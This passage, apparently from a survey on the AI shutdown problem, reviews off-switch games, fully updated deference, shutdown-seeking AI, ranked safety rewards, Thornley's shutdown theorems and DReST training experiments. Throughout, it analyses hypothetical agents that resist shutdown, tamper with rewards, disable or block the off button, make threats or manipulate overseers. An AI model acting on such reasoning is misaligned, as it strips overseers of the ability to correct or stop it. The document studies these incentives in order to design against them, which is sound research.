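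Their Theorem 2 covers a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is σ²R − |μ|C, where R measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the true value of U, and C is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting therefore becomes more attractive as the robot's uncertainty grows, and less attractive as its opinion about the action gets stronger.

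*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the normal distribution and the particular formula for human error, which it calls typically unrealistic. It finds that the robot's choice always depends on just five statistics of its beliefs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a model where the robot learns from the person's stated preferences. A robot without uncertainty never waits for a fallible person, and an uncertain robot does so only under some conditions.

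The robot may also overestimate how fallible people are. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* considers someone who has to choose between two options they can't compare. They may pick one today and the other next week, and the robot takes the reversal for an error. People who train language models collect preferences this way, asking annotators to pick the better of two answers, usually without letting them decline.

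Designers can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from.

### Wrong starting beliefs

In all of these results, the robot's own beliefs determine whether waiting is worthwhile, so those beliefs have to be reasonable to begin with. Carey and Everitt note that an agent of this kind may ignore instructions if its prior, the set of beliefs it starts with, is inaccurate. They credit the point to Carey's 2018 work on incorrigibility. This matters because people are most likely to need the switch when the programmers have made a mistake.

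Suppose a programming error makes the robot 99% sure that a harmful action is good, and the robot knows that the person misjudges actions 5% of the time. The person orders it to stop. The robot compares the probability that the action is bad and the person judged it correctly (0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095) with the probability that the action is good and the person misjudged it (0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495). It concludes that the action is still 84% likely to be good. If the error had left the harmful possibility out of the prior, no instruction could convince the robot that the action was harmful.

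As Thorstad argues, a request to stop is itself a warning, especially if people can say how strongly they feel. The arithmetic supports him when the possible harm is large. With the same 99% confidence and 5% error rate, suppose the bad outcome is worth −L instead of −10. Acting is worth 9.9 − 0.01L and waiting is worth 9.405 − 0.0005L, so the robot waits whenever L is more than about 52. A robot that takes catastrophe seriously will therefore defer to quite unreliable people. But it has to give the catastrophe some probability, and a robot with a faulty prior may give it none.

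Thorstad also mentions pushback from Neth's 2025 paper, *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The title is fair, because Theorem 1 holds only for an agent that values free information and expects to learn the truth from it. For example, a robot that expected to misread the person's decision could have reason to avoid seeing it.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that with other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the example, waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time is worth 5. Disabling the switch would be worth 5.5 if the robot could then study the person in some other way and judge with a 5% error rate.

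Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general version the problem of fully updated deference. An agent defers to people while it can still learn from them, but has no reason to defer once it has learned everything it can. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that also includes replies from both sides, illustrates the problem with an agent that has learned human values badly. It wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, but doesn't know which colour that is.

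Suppose there are three possible colours, and the agent scores 10 if it picks the right one and 0 otherwise. Guessing scores 3.3 on average. If the agent lets people switch it off, they will build a world that contains a lot of their favourite colour, which the agent scores at 4. It therefore prefers being switched off to guessing, but it can score 10 by resisting, finding out the colour and then making the paperclips.

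Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of the off-switch game, answered that the example assumes an absurd prior, in which people certainly want paperclips and only the colour is in doubt. If the prior excluded the true human values but included values 0.1% different from them, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value. He also argued that "keep observing" is an action the robot can announce. If there is any chance people would object to it, the robot has a reason to ask first, and if it is guaranteed to be harmless, nobody has a reason to worry.

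Yudkowsky replied that an agent stops learning when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. The agent can foresee this and defend itself in advance. He believes any rule people can currently state for learning human values would settle on something far from those values. With a perfect rule, the agent would do what people want, but they still couldn't switch it off.

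Astral Codex Ten says the main question is whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell's 99.9% figure assumes that small errors in the learned values cause small losses, and Yudkowsky denies that the errors will be small. Neither proves his claim, so the objection remains informal. But part of it doesn't depend on the size of the errors. Uncertainty makes the agent obey only while people's instructions can still teach it something, and an agent that has learned the wrong values also reaches a point where they no longer can.

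### An agent that wants to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down. If nothing stopped it, such an AI would press its shutdown button and be of no use. So people would block its access to the button until it had completed tasks. For example, they might lock the button in a safe that only an expert hacker could open and offer the AI access in return for work.

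This arrangement also works as a tripwire. If the AI learns to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down, so people discover the dangerous ability without having to monitor the AI directly. Other versions hide the shutdown procedure on a website, to detect an AI that gets online, or command the AI not to shut down, to detect one that learns to disobey.

Goldstein and Robinson claim two further benefits. First, the goal is easier to specify than human flourishing. Programmers could define shutdown as computing power falling below some threshold, and reward the AI in training whenever it presses a button. Second, the goal gives the AI less reason to go to extremes, because an AI that has shut down can't do anything more. An AI that has to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely sure it has made them, so it may keep using resources to check its count or make spares.

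Soares and colleagues had already objected to designs of this kind in 2015, and their Theorem 2 showed that an agent will try to cause its own shutdown if the reward for it is too high. An AI that wants only to be shut down will choose whatever makes shutdown most likely. If finishing its work leads to shutdown 95% of the time and making a frightening threat leads to it 96% of the time, it will make the threat, because it doesn't care about the harm this does. The objection is awkward because the sensible response to a dangerous AI is to switch it off, which gives this one what it wants.

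Goldstein and Robinson reply that the AI fails safely. If it produces disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, people switch it off and build the next version so that misbehaving is a worse way to get switched off than doing its work. One way to do this is a "slow shutdown", which reduces the AI's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone but is not quite off, so threatening people doesn't get it switched off. They say that to defeat the proposal, a critic would have to show that no set of such obstacles can work.

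Nobody has shown that, so the objection doesn't refute the whole approach. But the reply works much better for disturbing pictures than for an AI that can do serious harm before anyone reacts. People would also have to keep a threatening AI partly running when their instinct is to shut it down completely. Goldstein and Robinson accept that good obstacles might be impossible to build for a superintelligent agent. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only to test the development process, then building AIs with other goals for deployment, although those AIs would lack the tripwire.

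They list several other ways the design could fail. The AI might come to care about the button itself and disconnect it so that pressing it no longer causes a shutdown. It might want to shut down as many times as possible, which would give it a reason to survive each shutdown. If it thought its copies were also itself, it might try to destroy all of them, along with much of the world. It may also resist people who want to replace its goal, since a new goal would make it less likely to shut down.

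Goldstein and Robinson argue that a shutdown-seeking AI will want its helpers to be safe, and so will probably make them shutdown-seeking too. This seems doubtful, because the AI cares what a helper does only if it affects the AI's own chance of being shut down. A helper that keeps working after the AI is off doesn't affect that chance. An agent with the 2015 compensation has the same weakness.

### Separate rewards, with safety ranked first

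Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, begins with an impossibility result for agents that add up a single stream of rewards. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step. The environment contains three special elements:

- a shutdown action, after which the reward is 0 forever;
- a tampering action, which replaces every later reward with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward;
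- catastrophic states, which people would hate but which the reward function scores above 0.

Proposition 1 states that no single reward function can meet all five requirements of the 2015 paper in every environment of this kind. The proof has three parts. The agent resists shutdown whenever continuing is worth more than 0. It also tampers with its reward. If γ is 0.9 and genuine rewards never exceed 1, honest work earns at most 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while tampering that sets the reward to 3 earns 30. Finally, in some environments the agent can reach a very valuable resource only by way of a catastrophe, and the best plan does so.

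The proposition is less surprising than it sounds, because its assumptions nearly guarantee the result. The tampering action by definition yields more reward than any honest plan, and the agent counts the fake rewards as real. An agent that judged the future by its present reward function would expect no gain from tampering.

As an escape, Nayebi gives the agent five separate scores, in descending order of weight:

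1. Deference: +1 for announcing an action and waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals, which discourages irreversible actions.
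5. The task itself.

If task scores lie between −10 and 10 and the impact penalty is either 0 or 1, weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions. An agent that waits instead of acting gains 2 × 43 = 86 points for deference. It can lose at most 85 points on the other scores, made up of 44 for truthfulness, 21 for impact and 20 for the task. So it waits, even if it is 99.99% sure that the action is good and that the person is a toddler. Nayebi's Theorem 1 proves that in a one-round game, an agent following the best policy always waits, tells the truth, has the least possible impact and otherwise pursues the task.

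The agent's deference no longer depends on its uncertainty, so this design avoids the problems of the off-switch game. Nayebi cites a 2025 result by Garber and colleagues for a version of that game in which the person and the robot see different things. Giving the person more information can make that robot less willing to wait, because waiting itself conveys information. Nayebi's agent waits in either case. But its obedience comes from the rules of the game. If the person says "off", the agent is off and has no further move to refuse with.

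Deferring to people doesn't guarantee a good result. Proposition 2 gives an example in which the action is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1, and the person always lets the agent go ahead, so the person ends up with −2 even though the agent does everything right. Proposition 3 guarantees that the person won't end up worse than 0, on average, if they ask for a shutdown whenever they should and shutdown itself does no harm. As with indifference, the guarantee depends on the person making good decisions, and the agent can influence those decisions. It can't lie, but among the true, low-impact messages available, it picks the one that leads to the best expected task score.

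### One round and many rounds

The paper calls its ranking lexicographic, which normally means that no amount of a lower value can make up for any loss of a higher one. But the agent adds the five weighted scores into one number, and the ranking holds only because the weights are far enough apart for the stakes of a single round. Over many rounds, small gains on the task can add up and outweigh a violation.

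Nayebi deals with this in Theorem 3 by requiring that the safety margin in each round exceed everything the agent could gain later. Larger weights can achieve this only if γ is below a threshold that is at most 1/3. At γ = 1/3, the entire future counts for half as much as the present round, so the agent is extremely short-sighted. For agents that plan further ahead, Nayebi suggests capping the rewards.

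The theorem also allows for errors in the five scores, which in practice the agent would have to learn from data. The probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most the size of the error, times a constant, times a factor that grows with the number of rounds. With γ = 1/4, the factor is about 350,000 after ten rounds. If the constant is 1, an error of one in a million gives a bound of 35%, and a few more rounds make the bound useless. The agent might behave much better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

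The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds is weaker still. It requires the average task score in the worst safe situation to be at least as high as the maximum possible score in a round. Even if every round reached the maximum, the formula would allow no error.

Theorem 3 avoids Proposition 1 by assuming a limit on every later reward, which rules out tampering. Replacing the single reward would not be enough, because the agent still maximizes a discounted sum of one number per round, and the same proof would apply if the environment contained the tampering action. The design also handles successors by assumption, since Nayebi defines the action of creating an agent so that the new agent inherits the five scores.

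*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proposes a strict ranking in which evading a shutdown order is infinitely worse than doing badly at the task. This gives up the Archimedean property (roughly, that no value is infinitely larger than another). The preference has to depend on the order, because an agent that simply valued being off would want to shut down even when people told it to keep going.

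If the agent ranks the rules strictly above its task, no amount of task reward, over any number of rounds, can lead it to break them. But it would also abandon its whole task to cut the chance of a violation from one in a trillion to one in two trillion, a kind of waste that Soares and colleagues had worried about. With finite weights, the agent ignores such tiny risks, but a large enough gain can lead it to break the rules. The designer has to choose between these faults unless the agent can reduce the risk of a violation to exactly zero.

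### Checking an agent after a hack

The guarantees apply only while the five scores are in place, and an attacker might overwrite them. Nayebi therefore asks whether anyone could check any given agent after a hack. Proposition 4 shows that no program can decide, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate the safety conditions. For any computer program, we can build an agent that runs it and does something catastrophic if and only if the program halts. A perfect checker could then tell whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

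The result also holds if the checker can consult records from existing methods for supervising advanced AI, such as debates between AI systems. People could still verify particular agents, or allow only agents of a kind they know how to verify, although Nayebi thinks people are unlikely to accept this restriction.

Proposition 5 limits the question to a fixed number of steps. Nayebi claims that a checker can then use random sampling to decide quickly whether the agent has zero probability of a violation within those steps, without revealing private data such as the agent's weights. The checker simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to protect privacy, and declares the agent safe if the estimated violation rate is below 25%.

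This test doesn't establish what the proposition claims. An agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten will usually pass, because its estimated rate will be around 10%. No number of sample runs can show that a probability is exactly zero. In an ordinary test without added noise, about 3,000 runs without a violation would give 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand. An agent that misbehaves only after the last tested step would pass any number of runs.

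## General shutdown theorems and the move to incomplete preferences

Soares and colleagues proved their 2015 theorems for agents that maximize a numerical score. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about a much wider class of agents, assuming only that an agent has beliefs about what its actions lead to and prefers some results to others. A result may be a trajectory, which is a complete sequence of situations and actions, or a lottery, which assigns probabilities to several trajectories.

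### An agent that can prevent, leave or cause a press

Suppose an agent expects a 50% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, which lowers the probability to 10%, or try to cause one, which raises it to 90%. These actions use no resources and affect only the probability of a press.

Thornley's First Theorem shows what the agent will do if it meets six conditions:

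- Option Set Independence: its preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available.
- Backward Induction: it predicts what it would do or get at the next step, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: if two trajectories differ only in whether it tried to influence the button, it is indifferent between them.
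- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if it is indifferent between two results, it doesn't care how probability is divided between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Better Chances: it prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

By the third and fourth conditions, the agent's earlier action doesn't affect how good it is for the agent to be shut down or to stay on. The three actions therefore differ only in how likely they make each result. The chance of staying on is 90% if the agent prevents a press, 50% if it leaves the button alone and 10% if it causes a press. If the agent prefers staying on, even slightly, Better Chances implies that it prefers the 90% chance to the 50% chance and the 50% chance to the 10% chance, so it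 reliably prevents the press. If it prefers shutdown, even slightly, it reliably causes the press.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to maximize expected utility or have numerical scores. It doesn't even require complete preferences, although the other two theorems do. Thornley adds that the 2015 theorems show when an agent has an incentive to interfere with the button, whereas his give conditions under which it will act on that incentive.

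### Why exact indifference is a knife edge

The First Theorem doesn't apply to an agent with no preference between staying on and shutting down. The Second Theorem, which assumes only Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, shows that a useful agent with complete preferences can rarely lack such a preference.

Under these conditions, an agent that lacks a preference between two options must be exactly indifferent between them, so a small improvement to either option makes the agent prefer it. Suppose a fact-finding agent is indifferent between finding five facts in a short run and finding five in a long run. It prefers finding six facts in a long run to finding five in a long run, so it must also prefer finding six in a long run to finding five in a short run. Offered that choice, it has a reason to keep the button from being pressed.

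Thornley counts how often this happens. If the agent can find zero to five facts in either a short or a long run, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent ranks all the long runs against each other, so it can lack a preference between a given short run and at most one long run. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs. This share grows with the number of distinctions the agent makes. If it could find up to 999 facts, it would lack a preference in at most one pair in a thousand.

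Designers could avoid this by building an agent that doesn't care how many facts it finds, but the agent would then be useless. Armstrong's compensation avoids the problem in another way. Thornley classifies it as violating Option Set Independence, because it adjusts the agent's utility so that the two sides balance whatever options the agent faces. He calls this route promising but points to the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

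### What a patient agent will give up

Interfering with the shutdown button takes time and resources, so the agent might decide that it isn't worth the trouble. The Third Theorem addresses this possibility. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. It also assumes that the agent cares only about how well it does at each step and when the button is pressed, and that it is sometimes willing to accept less now for more later.

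Suppose the agent would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today, and that an extra day on which it finds nothing makes no difference to it. Then finding 50 facts today and stopping tomorrow morning is exactly as good as finding 50 today and none tomorrow. The agent prefers finding none today and 101 tomorrow to either of these, so it would give up the 50 facts it could find today if that kept it running to find 101 tomorrow. A more patient agent, one that would wait for 60 facts, would make the same sacrifice for a smaller gain.

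If the agent prefers being shut down to continuing, the argument works in reverse, and the agent will make sacrifices to be shut down. If it is indifferent, it will make sacrifices to prevent shutdown in some cases and to cause it in others. More patient agents will make larger sacrifices, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

The theorem is about which trajectories the agent prefers, and Thornley says only that it suggests a willingness to use resources to influence the button. An agent may never be offered a trade it would accept. He considers training agents to be impatient, which would work if people could ensure that interfering with the button took more resources than the agent would give up. But impatience also makes an agent less useful.

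Thornley is more doubtful about training an agent to dislike interfering with its button, which would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Nayebi's ranked rewards are a similar approach. People can punish an agent in training for blocking access to the button, but the agent could also build a decoy, make threats, give misleading arguments or have another agent do the blocking. It might learn to avoid only the tricks it was punished for. An unusually large gain might outweigh even a general aversion. This objection is informal, but the Third Theorem supports it by showing why a patient agent would go to some trouble to find a new trick.

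### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Two of the three theorems need Completeness, so Thornley proposes dropping it. His online post *The Shutdown Problem* describes agents with preferential gaps, like those of a person who can't choose between careers as an accountant and as a clown, even if the pay for one rises slightly.

Thornley's first principle is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory's length is the time until someone presses the shutdown button, and all trajectories in which nobody ever presses it count as the same length. A fact-finding agent that satisfies POST prefers finding six facts to finding five if the two trajectories have the same length, but it has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, however many facts it finds in each.

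People's gaps are narrower than this, since the undecided person would presumably become a clown for an extra billion dollars. Thornley acknowledges the difference but sees no reason to think gaps have a maximum size, and he suggests testing this by training.

Because a trajectory's length depends only on when people press the button, the agent can still protect itself from other dangers. Suppose a money-making agent knows that they will press it at the sixth step. If the agent crosses a busy road now, it has a 50% chance of earning $5 and a 50% chance of being hit by a car and earning $1, for an average of $3. If it waits a step for the road to clear, it earns $4. Either way, the trajectory has the same length, so the agent can prefer the $4 and wait.

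POST removes the agent's reason to prevent a press, but it doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to leave the button alone. An indifferent agent would refuse to pay even a small cost to change the chance of a press. An agent with a gap might not refuse, since small losses needn't break its ties. Thornley therefore adds a second principle, Timestep Dominance, and illustrates it with a choice between leaving the button alone and blocking it:

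| Action | Total if shutdown comes at step 2 | Total if shutdown comes at step 3 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Block | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

Blocking the button loses the agent a point at the first step but makes a longer run much more likely, so an agent that maximizes its expected total blocks it. But for any given shutdown time, leaving the button alone gives a higher total. One action timestep-dominates another if its expected total is at least as high for every shutdown time and higher for at least one. Under Thornley's principle, the agent prefers the dominating action, so it leaves the button alone no matter how much blocking would improve its chance of a longer run.

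Thornley extends this case to all cases by assuming that resisting shutdown always uses resources the agent could have put toward its task. If so, some way of not resisting always timestep-dominates resisting. The safety of the whole design depends on this informal premise.

Sami Petersen, who works with Thornley, proved that a general version of Timestep Dominance follows from POST and one further rule. The rule sorts results into groups whose members the agent can compare with each other, and requires the agent to prefer an option that is at least as good within every group and better within at least one. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), Thornley proved that POST and some other conditions imply a property he calls Neutrality+, which means that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length is. In the table, an agent that weights the two lengths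 equally scores leaving at (1 + 3)/2 = 2 and blocking at (0 + 2)/2 = 1, and any other fixed weights also favour leaving.

Timestep Dominance doesn't make the agent short-sighted. Suppose it can spend, earning 1 point now and nothing afterwards, or invest, earning nothing now and 10 points at every later step. Spending earns more if shutdown comes at once and investing earns more if it comes later, so neither action dominates. The designers can add another rule for such cases. For example, if the agent maximizes its expected total among the undominated actions, it invests.

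### Theft, the coin toss and successors

An agent that ignores the chance of being stopped will also take risks that a cautious agent avoids. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn $1 honestly at the first step, with a 1% chance that people shut it down at the next, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of shutdown. If it survives, it earns $1 a step until it shuts down at step 100. Working has an expected total of about $98 and stealing about $3, but the agent steals because stealing earns $1 more for any given shutdown time.

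Thornley argues that an agent that cares only about money and how long it runs cannot avoid this. An agent whose programmers are almost certain to stop it can concentrate on its work and earn $2 before the likely shutdown, or spend some effort disabling the button, earn $1 and almost certainly carry on. The amounts and probabilities are the same as in the theft example, so an agent that refuses to steal because it would probably be stopped must also disable its button. This is a small impossibility result. Thornley accepts the theft because the thief lets people shut it down, and they can then retrain it to count stealing as a loss.

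The incentive to manage the news can also return. Suppose that in the 2015 coin toss, heads gives the agent 10 points and tails gives nothing, but the agent receives the points only if it is still running. An agent that watches the toss gets 5 points on average if it keeps running and 0 if people stop it. An agent that builds an arm to press the button on tails gets 10 if it keeps running and 0 if it is stopped. Building the arm therefore timestep-dominates watching, and Thornley's principle requires the agent to build it. If building the arm uses up one point, the agent that builds it gets 9 or −1, and neither action dominates.

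This matches Thornley's own assessment that his principle doesn't compel an agent to manage the news when doing so uses up resources. He expects to find additional rules that prevent it, but some natural candidates would make things worse. For example, an agent that gave each length a weight of one half would score the arm at 4 and watching at 2.5.

The building site is a harder case. Software that stopped on command scored 99 there, and software that ignored the command scored 100. Timestep Dominance requires the agent to write the unsafe software if it scores a point higher no matter when people shut the agent down. The principle therefore doesn't ensure that an agent's successors are safe, and Thornley doesn't claim that it does. He expects that designers will have to train agents separately to build only obedient helpers and to repair a broken button.

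Thornley argues that this extra training should be easier with his agents. Suppose an agent has learned to want its shutdown button fixed, but is satisfied with connecting nine of the ten necessary wires. A money-maximizing agent has a strong reason to leave out the tenth wire, since a working button could end its earnings early. Thornley's agent has no such reason, provided that connecting the tenth wire costs nothing extra.

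In an online post, Audere proved another theorem about two conditions that an agent seemingly has to meet to be both useful and safe to shut down. Any agent that meets both has cyclic preferences, for example preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Thornley thinks he can overcome this challenge but lists it among the issues he still has to address.

### Dominated choices

A long-standing argument against incomplete preferences is that they can leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose someone has an offer to work as an accountant for $50,100. They have no preference between this job and one as a clown, so they may swap. They also have no preference between the clown job and an accountant job at $50,000, so they may swap again. They have now lost $100 without ever choosing an option they liked less than the one they held. The final job is a dominated choice, because they could have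 kept the same job at higher pay. If incomplete preferences lead to such losses, we might expect a capable agent to complete its preferences.

John Wentworth and David Lorell develop a form of this argument in an online post, *Why Not Subagents?* Thornley takes a lack of preference between two options to mean that the agent sometimes chooses one and sometimes the other, whereas Wentworth and Lorell take it to mean that the agent keeps whatever it already has. Such an agent doesn't fall for the two job swaps, because it refuses the first.

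But an agent with incomplete preferences can still do badly when it doesn't know which offer it will get. Suppose an agent judges everything on speed and comfort, and accepts a change only if neither gets worse. It has a 50% chance of being offered 3 points of speed for 1 of comfort, and a 50% chance of being offered 3 points of comfort for 1 of speed. The agent refuses either offer and gains nothing. If it had committed in advance to accepting whichever offer came, it would gain an average of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1 point on each measure. The commitment makes it act as if it had one score that weighted speed and comfort equally. Such cases are counterexamples to particular ways of choosing. The broader claim, that a capable agent will end up acting as if its preferences were complete, is an informal objection to Thornley's proposal.

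Petersen answered with theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. In it, an agent avoids dominated choices by comparing whole plans instead of taking each offer separately. The agent rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan, picks one of the rest, and follows it. The person with the job offers would rule out the plan of swapping twice, since keeping the first job is better. They could still become a clown, but would then refuse to become an accountant again for $50,000.

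In the speed and comfort example, the agent has four plans. It rules out refusing both offers, because accepting both is better. Accepting both, accepting only the speed offer and accepting only the comfort offer all remain, because none of them is worse than another on both measures. The agent can therefore avoid a sure loss without completing its preferences, which disproves the claim that incomplete preferences must lead to dominated choices.

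The gaps may stop affecting what the agent does, because each of the three remaining plans is also the best plan for some agent with complete preferences. For example, an agent that accepts only the speed offer acts like one that gives speed more than three quarters of the weight. A clown who refuses the $50,000 accountant's job acts as if they preferred being a clown. Participants in the forum discussion call this trammelling.

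Trammelling matters for shutdown because it can create something like a preference about run length. Suppose a POST agent turns down a short run with six facts in favour of a long run with two. If somebody later offers it a short run with five facts, it has to refuse, since it could have had six. It now acts as if it preferred a long run with two facts to a short run with five, even though POST gives it no such preference. Thornley concedes that an agent facing a wide enough variety of choices will eventually behave as if its preferences were complete. He leaves open how much of a problem this is likely to be.

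Wentworth replied that planning ahead doesn't remove the danger, because the agent may lock in a plan to control the button. Suppose an agent can plan either to leave the button alone or to take it over and run for as long as it likes. POST gives it no preference between these plans, so it may choose the takeover. If it must then act consistently with its plan, it will carry the takeover out. This objection, which is also informal, shows that Petersen's theorems can protect the agent from dominated choices while people lose control of the button.

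Thornley's answer relies on Timestep Dominance. Taking over the button uses up resources, so it does worse for at least one time of shutdown and better for none, and the agent rejects it. He makes the same argument about the gaps in the agent's preferences. Filling them in would use up resources and gain the agent nothing at any time of shutdown, so it should leave them alone.

The answer works if controlling the button is useful only for changing when the agent shuts down, but not if it also helps with the task. In Thornley's own example, a money-making agent builds a lemonade stand in the most profitable spot, which is on top of the shutdown button. Nobody can then reach the button, although the agent isn't trying to prevent shutdown. The stand earns more money there no matter when shutdown comes, so Timestep Dominance favours building it. This is a counterexample to the claim that agents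 of this kind always leave people in control of the button.

Thornley hopes people can prevent such accidents, and he points out that an agent that isn't trying to undermine its programmers is much easier to manage than one that is. That seems right for simple tasks like running a lemonade stand, but it is less reassuring when an agent finds that the most productive computers in the building are the ones that control the shutdown button.

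### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley defines a preference as a disposition to choose one option reliably, so an agent that chooses randomly between a short and a long run has no preference between them. He proposes training agents to choose randomly between run lengths with a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

The agent goes through the same situation several times, and its memory is wiped after each episode. In every episode it receives a preliminary reward for doing its task well. The trainers multiply this by λⁿ, where λ is between 0 and 1 and n is how many times the agent has already chosen an episode of the same length in the series. The reward for repeating a length therefore shrinks each time. The agent would do best by alternating between lengths, but it can't remember its earlier choices, so its best option is to choose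 at random.

For example, suppose there are ten episodes and two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the preliminary reward is 1 for any episode in which the agent does as well as the chosen length allows. An agent that always picks the same length earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or about 6.5 in total. An agent that picks the length by tossing a fair coin each time earns about 8.0 on average.

An agent that chooses randomly between options may still spend resources to change the odds of getting each one. Thornley expects ordinary training to teach it not to. He imagines a robot that fetches coffee and doesn't care which of two identical cups it gets. If it bribed the barista to make the left cup more likely, it would waste its owner's money, and its trainers would penalize it. He hypothesizes that an agent that learns not to spend resources on such shifts in general will also not spend them to shift the chance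 of an early shutdown.

He also argues that the training avoids some familiar difficulties. Trainers can apply the discount mechanically, without detecting subtle manipulation. They can also start at the beginning of reinforcement learning, before the agent is capable enough to fake good behaviour. If the agent never comes to prefer long runs, it has no such preference to hide.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), Thornley, Roman and colleagues tried the method on simple agents that move around small grids, and scored them on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which measures how evenly it spreads its choices. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent picks each half the time, about 0.47 if it picks one 90% of the time, and 0 if it always picks the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available reward that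 the agent collects, given the length it chose. The agents learned to be both neutral and useful, which Thornley and colleagues describe as some initial evidence that the method could work for advanced agents.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the experiment to deep reinforcement learning agents, which use neural networks, and to language models. They wanted to test whether agents trained with DReST would remain neutral and useful in situations they hadn't met in training. On a grid, the agent moves one square at a time, collects coins by stepping on them, and can step on a button that lengthens the game.

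Thorstad reports that the agents scored close to the maximum for both neutrality and usefulness on the grids, and Cullen and colleagues conclude that the method may be a promising way to remove shutdown resistance. In an online post, also titled *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, they explain that today's agents are too weak to be an immediate threat and that the danger comes from future ones. Success on small grids doesn't show what future agents would do if they could gain a lot by resisting shutdown.

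### Two criticisms from Thorstad

Thorstad accepts Thornley's proofs but disputes what they imply. He gives the example of his dog, who picks up something foul on a walk and drops it when told to. The dog prefers eating it to not eating it, but once told to drop it, he prefers dropping it. Thorstad argues that Thornley's First Theorem describes preferences without such an instruction, whereas people who want to stop a dangerous agent will have asked it to stop.

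He therefore adds an earlier step to Thornley's model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down. The request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, so the agent may come to prefer shutdown. It also changes the trajectories the agent is comparing, since some now include disobeying a request. An agent that cares about people's wishes would not be indifferent between obeying and disobeying, so Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation would fail.

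This informal objection concerns how the theorems are used, and its point about evidence leaves the First Theorem intact. If a request makes the agent prefer being shut down, the theorem implies that it will press the button, which is what Thorstad wants in a catastrophe. The point about disobedience applies only to agents that care enough about people's wishes. Thorstad argues that even an agent far from perfectly obedient can avoid causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Thornley worries that training won't reliably produce even that much concern. The theorems can't be used to settle this disagreement because they take the agent's preferences as given.

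A preference that begins with the request also doesn't affect what the agent does before it. An agent that obeys when asked, but would rather not be asked, has a reason to prevent the request. The 2015 designs had the same problem, and needed separate requirements for obeying the button and for not preventing a press.

Thorstad also argues that neutrality makes agents perform worse, which he calls a safety tax. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that they will have more money if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they go to jail for evasion. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, a neutral agent does as well as it can for whatever length it ends up with, but doesn't count a better length as an advantage.

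Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run and 9 in a long run. An agent that maximizes coins always chooses the long run and gets 9, while a neutral agent, which chooses each length half the time, averages 5. Both get a perfect score for usefulness because each collects every coin available in the run it chose. If the long run offered 99 coins, the neutral agent would average 50. With two equally likely lengths, it can lose at most half of the possible reward, but with ten equally likely lengths and coins only in the longest, it would lose 90%.

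The case shows that an agent can have perfect scores for neutrality and usefulness without being useful in the ordinary sense. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. How much the loss matters depends on who decides the length. If people want all 9 coins, they can let the agent run for longer, and it will collect them. The agent loses coins only when it chooses the length itself, as when a job overruns and nobody is available to extend it. Letting it choose a longer run to get more coins would give it the preference for longer runs that Thornley's proposal is meant to remove.

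## Trust in successors through proof

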